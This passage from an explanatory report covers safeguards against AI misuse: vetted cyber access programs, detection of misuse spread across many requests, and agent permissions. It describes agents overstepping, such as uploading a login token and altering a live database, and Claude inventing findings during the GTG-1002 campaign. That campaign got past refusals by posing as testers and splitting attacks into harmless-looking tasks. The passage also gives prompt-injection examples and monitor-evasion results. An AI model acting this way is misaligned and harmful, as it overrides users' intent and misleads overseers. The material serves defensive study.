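Anthropic has also found a way to let more people benefit from Mythos without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who can only receive a suggested patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so.

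In August 2026 Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its tool for scanning code. The customer chooses the code, Mythos looks for flaws, and the tool returns a description, severity rating and proposed fix for each one. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products in this way.

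This is an action-level gate built into the product's design. Users can't make free-form requests, so there are none to judge. But an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's code. The tool is for code that the customer owns, and ownership is hard to establish for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's roughly 50 original partners because they build or maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists some of the flaws that Anthropic had already found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

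By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access.

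Anthropic estimated at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. A company can't choose that many partners by hand, which helps explain the move to open applications in October. Existing Glasswing members joined the Specialized tier without applying again for the models they already used.

#### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

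Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had helped find over 100,000 flaws by October. The number fixed is much harder to establish, and the public evidence isn't encouraging.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's public record of its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 individually and marked 217 as fixed. Between early September and early November, the total grew by 11,813 and recorded fixes grew by 15, or about 790 new findings per fix.

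These figures probably make Glasswing look worse than it is. Garrity's own search found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number Anthropic had marked as fixed. Anthropic updates its record only occasionally. The record also seems to cover mainly open-source software, so it would miss most of the flaws that partners such as Apple or Microsoft fixed in their own products.

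Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders want to fix flaws before anybody exploits them, so the number would be low if the project worked. It would also be low if the flaws had never mattered much, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

False alarms are a more serious problem for the people who maintain the software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's breakdown, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still awaiting a decision. So the curl project rejected 76% of those it had finished assessing, while Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine.

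One project isn't a fair sample, and Anthropic's figure may cover only findings its staff had reviewed. In October the company said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually checked only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. These maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves, and many maintainers are volunteers.

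Anthropic (2026) accepts that Glasswing hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Letting in more people who can find flaws won't solve this on its own, because there are too few people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic has since launched a free scanner for open-source projects and a $35 million fund, part of which will pay for patching.

### Verified access for biology

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers whose work the biology classifiers block. Liu notes that the program opened alongside Mythos 5.1 and gives vetted users more permissive safeguards in that field. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology.

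The case for allowing flagged requests from verified users is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A provider therefore has more reason to apply a strict classifier to verified users' biology requests too.

### The case for favouring defenders

In 2025, policy researchers set out the reasoning behind such programmes under the name "differential access", which means shaping who can use a powerful system so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They object to the usual practice of restricting a capability for everyone because of what the worst user could do with it. A determined attacker may use an open-weight model, steal a closed one, or work for a government that can build its own. A universal block then mostly affects people who follow the rules,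 and leaves them facing attacks made with tools they can't use.

Under differential access, the restrictions grow with the risk. A developer would promote modest capabilities to defenders, offer stronger ones to vetted users, and limit the most dangerous to a few. Even those few might receive only the results, for instance if the developer ran simulated attacks for them.

The developer would choose defenders by how well they can use and protect the model, and by how much harm an attack on them would cause. These criteria often conflict, because schools, hospitals and water utilities are important targets but many lack the staff to use such a model or keep its credentials safe. One solution is to give their suppliers access, since a software company that fixes its product protects every customer who installs the update. Anthropic applied this reasoning in June when it estimated that a major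 attack on most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The strategy's success depends largely on whether defenders can find flaws, check them, write fixes and get users to install them before attackers have a comparable model. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the leading models in cyberattacks, and Glasswing had been running for seven months when Garrity counted 217 recorded fixes. Even if the true number is several times higher, defenders seem to have wasted much of their head start on open-source software. That is a reason to spend more on fixing flaws, but it doesn't show that attackers should have had the model at the same time.

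### Who counts as a defender

Under these programmes, a few companies decide who gets the best security tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in who gets access, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which other security companies may build products on Mythos.

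Anthropic's best reply is that it now publishes its criteria and accepts applications from individuals. A freelance researcher can apply for Defense Access without knowing anyone at the company and should hear back within two days. This is a large improvement on Glasswing's hand-picked partners, though Anthropic still makes the decision and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. When Glasswing launched, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right place for such work. That would reduce the conflict of interest, provided the body didn't depend on AI companies for funding.

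Governments have made some of these choices too. When the US partially lifted its order on Mythos 5 in June, about 100 organisations got access first. That same day, OpenAI limited its new Sol model to approved customers at the Trump administration's request (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Fable research and said the risks were no greater than those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

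A government knows things that an AI company doesn't, such as who operates the power grid and which firms its intelligence services suspect. But it can favour allies or punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and asks that the process be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. The unpublished June order did not meet this standard, because it gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern behind it.

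#### Exclusion by region and by customer

Some defenders can't qualify, however good their evidence is. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) includes the legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over access among its grounds for refusal. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

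The concern about compulsion is reasonable, since an honest company can pass every check and still have to obey a government that demands its login. But acting on it means excluding people for what their government might do, and a hospital's security team can't change its country's laws. Supporters of exclusion can answer that a hospital in an excluded country still benefits when someone elsewhere repairs the software it uses. This is true of widely used software like Windows or Linux, but not of a local patient records system that only the hospital's own country uses.

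#### Surveillance in exchange for access

Vetted users also give up privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade: security specialists accept closer monitoring to get a model without its usual filters. The monitoring records may be unusually sensitive, because a tester's prompts can reveal flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole the records could use those flaws to break into the client's systems.

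Providers have removed many of the blocks that would stop a vetted user who turns out to be malicious, so they need some record to catch that person. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change an organisation's existing data retention settings, but an organisation that uses GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing. Such arrangements will probably suit large companies better than freelancers, who have less bargaining power and no cloud infrastructure of their own.

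#### The value of a vetted account

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it permits uses that the classifiers would normally block. The device rules, short-lived keys and hardware logins make a vetted account harder to steal. They help much less when a member shares access willingly, as a contractor's employee reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

The user caps limit how many people each organisation can let in, but not the programme's total. If all 200 or so Glasswing members filled 25 places in the Specialized tier, about 5,000 people would have access to Anthropic's most permissive settings. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, Anthropic should expect about five leaks.

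A provider can reduce the harm from such leaks by giving each person only the access their work requires. Anthropic advises members to give most security staff Defense Access and to reserve the Specialized tier for people whose work the Red Team tier still blocks. An outsider who borrowed a Defense account could then analyse malware, but classifiers should still block a request for an attack on a company's network. Those classifiers can make mistakes, so the provider also has to monitor the account's activity over time.

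## Detecting misuse that shows only across many requests

Monitoring an account over time can reveal harm that no single request would show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Nothing in the conversations showed that the users believed they were talking to humans, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. An identity check wouldn't have been enough to identify the misuse either, because honest companies also make companion apps.

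Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests can hide its purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building malware, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was mundane office work, but together they formed a scheme to get around European trade controls.

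### From stored records to a ban

A provider has to keep records to notice such patterns, since a request that looks harmless may matter only in light of something found later. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application named a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

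The provider then groups accounts that seem to belong together. In the distillation campaigns, the accounts Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Evidence can also come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registration email had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

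Some links between accounts depend more on behaviour than on identity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and asked for comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Any one of those comments could have been a sincere opinion.

Linking accounts on weak evidence can group unrelated users together. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so if two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trait, about 500,000 pairs would share it by coincidence. Requiring two independent traits of that rarity would bring the expected number below one. But real traits are seldom independent. For example, colleagues in one office may share a network, a company card and working hours.

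OpenAI found an X account that had posted material from two influence operations, but judged that this wasn't enough to prove the operations were connected.

Linking accounts correctly can expose ones that look innocent on their own. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If the provider bans only the ninth, the team can carry on from the others. But if it bans all nine and a link is wrong, a freelancer with no connection to the team loses an account.

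People still do part of this work. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

After a ban, the provider can share indicators, such as email addresses and server addresses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI once told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account producing tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous Kenyan opinion.

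### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Much of the research on automating this detection concerns a smaller problem, in which all the pieces of a task arrive in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into harmless-looking requests, usually about seven per task, along with 583 harmless tasks. Google's Gemma 4 played an AI agent carrying out the requests. The paper tested several models as the monitor, but the results below are from Gemma 4 in that role too. The monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation went on and raised a flag when a score reached a threshold.

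They also measured whether the flag came at a useful time. In one conversation, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user before the agent had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft. The monitor therefore gets credit for timing only if it first flags the conversation after the agent first commits to a harmful act and before the whole task is complete.

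With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, four designs gave these results:

| Monitor | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at a useful time | Calls to the monitoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 1 per agent message |
| Reads everything so far, judges the overall intent | 96% | 17% | 1 per message |
| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 1 per agent message |
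| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges those | 93% | 50% | 2 per agent message |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed tasks from 22% to as little as 4%. But the monitor that missed the fewest tasks also had the worst timing, mainly because it flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The timing scores are also somewhat inflated, since they fell by about 12 percentage points on average when Pramod and colleagues set the thresholds in advance using separate conversations.

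An early flag matters less if it only prompts a closer look. Harmful conversations are rare, so at this setting nearly all flagged conversations would be harmless, and a provider couldn't ban users on the basis of these flags. It could instead use the monitor as a first stage, as Anthropic does with its probes, and send flagged conversations to a stricter check.

The compute needed grows faster than the number of calls, because a monitor that rereads everything has more to read each time. In a conversation of 70 equally long messages, checking each message alone means reading 70 messages' worth of text, while rereading the full history at every message means reading 70 × 71 / 2, or 2,485. Storing earlier computations can avoid much of the repetition, but the compute needed still grows with the length of the history. Following one customer for months this way would take far more compute than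 following one chat.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Such a record is also shorter than a full transcript, so it may suit long-term monitoring better.

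The monitors also handled refusals poorly. When the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. A provider might well want to know about those users, but counting each flag as completed harm would overstate what they achieved.

One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, and nobody in the main tests tried to fool the monitor. The detection rates are therefore probably higher than a provider would get against a determined attacker, who can also start a new conversation or open another account.

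### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group doing this on a large scale. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-in attempts succeeded.

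The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their framework, built around Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, divided each attack into technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network, checking a password or extracting data. Separate Claude agents did the jobs without being shown the malicious purpose behind them, and the framework combined their results over several days.

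A person chose the target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness, and wrote and tested an attack on it. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours. The human operator spent two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

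Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

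A real testing firm might have sent very similar requests and automated them too. But it would have had permission from each of the 30 organisations, and Anthropic had no routine way to check for that permission at the time. Applicants for Red Team Access are now asked for some evidence of permission before approval.

Anthropic doesn't give the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. The bans came after the successful break-ins, and the group seems to have given other teams its access to the victims' networks. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a company's network, so the warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did.

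### How long misuse lasts, and who returns

Some cases in Anthropic's 2026 report show how long misuse lasted, though the report gives no average time to detection. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using stolen API keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although the classifiers kept that work on Anthropic's weakest models.

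Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they probably leave out misuse that it stopped within minutes. Still, detection that takes weeks is slow compared with the attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring this slow can protect later victims but not the first.

Banned users often come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the May bans, and within weeks was developing the platform from subscriptions registered under new identities. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably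 from Russia, that also returned.

Because new accounts are cheap, a ban's effect depends heavily on how quickly the provider imposes it. Suppose a replacement account costs $30. If it lasts three weeks, the attacker pays $1.43 per day of access. If the provider closes each account within an hour, round-the-clock access costs at least $720 a day, and the attacker has to keep starting over.

Anthropic therefore tries to recognise returning users by their behaviour, and aims to ban whole organisations instead of single accounts. It can also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail the check. This spares most users an ID check, but it works only on people whose behaviour has already raised suspicion.

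### Where the trail ends

Stolen keys make account data misleading. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so the records pointed to the victims. A provider that closed such an account would cut off a legitimate customer, while the attacker moved to another key. Resellers cause the opposite problem by putting many people behind one account. Anthropic found one reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A monitor that treated the account as one person would have mixed that work with the other customers'.

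Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't compare it with earlier ones. After the May bans, researchers on the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through partners with such agreements. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its most advanced biology capabilities requires both data retention and evidence about users and their institutions. That would mean keeping sensitive records on many honest scientists. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

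Attackers can also divide their work between providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. Anthropic sent the relevant details to the other providers. Such sharing can give each provider information it lacks, but it can't cover models that attackers run themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider programme used locally installed models, especially Chinese ones.

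A ban can also come after the user has what they needed. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further development with Claude, but the finished platform runs on the agency's own computers with a local model.

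## Setting permissions for AI agents

A business that connects an AI agent to its email and payment systems knows which agent it installed and which employee the agent works for. The agent can still pay a fraudster if a stranger hides an instruction in an invoice or the agent misunderstands what the employee wants. In both cases, the right agent is acting for the right person with valid credentials, so an identity check would not stop the payment.

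Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than its user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that someone planted, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic had already logged several incidents in which agents went too far. One agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database.

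### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, could name a file for saving debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators let it write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging information.

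The compiler had permissions from two sources, the user and the operators, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, since the operating system could already identify which program was trying to write to the file.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two sources of permission, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, or access tokens, with which the user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing a name. A user with no token for the billing file can't send output there, because the compiler uses its own token only for the statistics.

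### Prompt injection

An AI agent is easier to confuse than other deputies because it takes instructions in ordinary language. Hiding instructions in material the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types them.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The agent has access to the file even though the sender doesn't, so if the agent obeys, the payroll system records an ordinary request from an authorised agent.

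Capabilities alone help less with AI agents than they did with the compiler. The compiler's code determined which token it used for which file, and no user could change that code. A language model chooses which token to use while running, after reading text that an attacker may have written. If it holds one token for the payroll file and another for sending email, that text may cause it to use both and email the payroll data.

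### Restricting the agent by who it is

The simplest actor-level measure is to give each agent its own identifier instead of letting it log in as the employee who uses it. The company can then tell from its logs whether the employee or the agent made a payment, and it can shut off the agent without locking out the employee.

A delegated credential contains more information: whom the agent is acting for, what it may do, and when its permission expires. Many websites already use a version of this when they ask for limited access to someone's calendar or contacts. The agent's rights are the overlap of two sets:

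agent's rights = user's rights ∩ rights delegated for the task

Suppose a clerk can open 5,000 customer files and send email to anyone. An agent summarising one file for the clerk needs to read that file for a few minutes, but it doesn't need to send email. If its credential allows only that access, a hijacked agent could write a false summary but couldn't leak the other 4,999 files. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second credential should grant no more than the first. Otherwise, agents could gain rights by delegating to each other.

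Issuing a credential for every task is a lot of work, so many companies will probably assign roles instead. A role gives an agent broader access than a single-task credential does. If a company has 5,000 customer files, an agent whose role is to summarise them can read them all. The South Korean lawyer Kwang-wook Lee (2026), in the column *AI & Law*, recommends separating the right to view data from the right to change it, and the right to write a message from the right to send it.

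Both methods require someone to predict what the agent will need. That is easy for a request for a summary but much harder for one like "sort out the problem with this order", which might involve old emails, a refund and a courier's website. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping, and its user has a reason to grant it every permission.

A government could also require agents to register. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registration and identification rules for autonomous agents, and a registry of advanced models. The argument for the model registry is that governments can't regulate models they don't know about, and that they could enforce rules by suspending a model's registration. Business customers would have to check that the registration was valid, possibly every time they used the model, so a suspension would quickly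 stop its use. If the same rule applied to agents, a bank could refuse a payment from any agent whose registration had lapsed, but it would still accept one from a registered agent that was obeying a hidden instruction.

### Asking the user to approve each step

Action-level gates for agents usually start with an allowlist of actions that need no further check. Claude Code can read files and search text without asking, because neither changes anything. It used to ask the user by default before running a command or modifying a file.

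People who see dozens of permission requests a day tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. This weakens user approval as a gate, which should otherwise work very well because users know what they meant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, since a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others.

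Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

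Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). However, the testers had no real project to lose and may have been less careful than people working on their own code. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default.

Users also write rules to avoid the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can run almost anything, so they restrict which program the agent uses but hardly restrict what it does. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

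### Letting a classifier approve routine steps

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces most approval requests with a classifier like those that screen chatbot requests, but this one judges the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or using outside services, go to the classifier. It first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before deciding.

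Anthropic measured both stages on harmless actions by its own employees' agents, on real cases where an agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real oversteps missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through more dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

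The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the material because it may contain injected instructions. If an agent reads a file containing instructions to send passwords to a website and then tries to do so, the classifier can evaluate the attempt without having seen the file. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

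When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. Letting the agent continue after a block makes false positives much less disruptive. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a mistaken block, an agent taking 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one, so a system that ended the session at every block would be hard to use.

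Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. By then, Anthropic had paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode's classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding tool, followed the injected instructions 5.83% of the time.

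The result for Claude is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. Most of the resistance apparently came from the models themselves. The testers designed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might succeed more often.

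In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the kind of work they were doing could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

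### Policies that a program can check

A classifier has to interpret what the user meant and can get it wrong. Another option is to turn the user's request into a written policy and have an ordinary program enforce it. *CapLite* (2026) describes one such system, Progent, which generates a policy from the request, always allows certain read-only tools, checks every other action before it happens, and updates the policy after each successful action.

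Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's rent. The policy might allow one transfer of a fixed amount to the landlord's account. If a hidden instruction in the bank statement persuades the agent to pay somebody else, the program rejects the payment because the account number is wrong.

Researchers often compare such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains attacks. It measures how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure. One simple defence repeats the user's request after the agent has read untrusted text. *CapLite* tested it on eight models, which completed an average of 47.6% of tasks without attacks and 40.3% under attack. Of 7,432 attacks, 969 (13%) succeeded.

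AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a version in which the attacks adapt. A language model writes an injection, tries it on the protected agent, and then writes a better one. The model is told only whether each injection worked, not which defence the agent uses.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but only one of the five, Progent, held up against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a classifier, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these results are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often attacks succeed against current agents. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers with access to the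 model's weights and full knowledge of the defence beat many published defences more than 90% of the time.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request left the action open. Ma and colleagues divided requests into three groups. Some specify both the action and its details, such as paying £900 to a particular account. Others specify the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the attached bill. The rest leave even the action open, such as doing whatever an email asks.

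Vague requests also make it hard to write a policy. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the landlord's email asks, an attacker who alters the email can give instructions that fall within what the user authorised. The program has no narrower request to check them against.

### Tracking where the data came from

A third approach restricts what an agent may do with information based on where it came from. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known example, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that CaMeL combines two language models with an interpreter, an ordinary program that keeps track of the data. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as computer code. The second reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. The interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.

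Suppose a user writes: "Email Tuesday's meeting notes to Bob. His new address is in his last message." The first model might produce this plan:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = extract("Bob's new address", message)
notes   = open_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the message. On the second line, it asks the second model to find the address. On the third, it opens the notes. It now holds three values with these labels:

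| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| message | incoming email | the user and Bob |
| address | incoming email | the user and Bob |
| notes | the user's files | the user and people who attended the meeting |

Suppose an attacker forged Bob's message and included an instruction to send the payroll file to eve@example.com. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything. The first model never receives the message, so the plan still contains one email and no payroll file.

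A cleverer attacker would write that Bob's new address is eve@example.com. The plan would then run as written, but with the wrong address. Before sending an email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which in this case might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Eve's address isn't on the list for the meeting notes, so the interpreter stops the email.

The policy would also stop the email if the message really were from Bob, because his new address wouldn't be on the list either. A real address and a fake one would both come from an incoming email, and the labels don't show which is genuine. The system could ask the user to confirm the address, which brings back the approval request, but only for this unusual step. If the user had typed the address, a policy could let it through because its source would be the user.

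CaMeL doesn't check whether information is true. If the user had asked for a summary of Bob's message, the attacker could still have made the summary false. The method also works best when a model can plan the task before reading anything. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new branch, so CaMeL is a poor fit for a request to follow whatever instructions an email contains.

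### When agents instruct other agents

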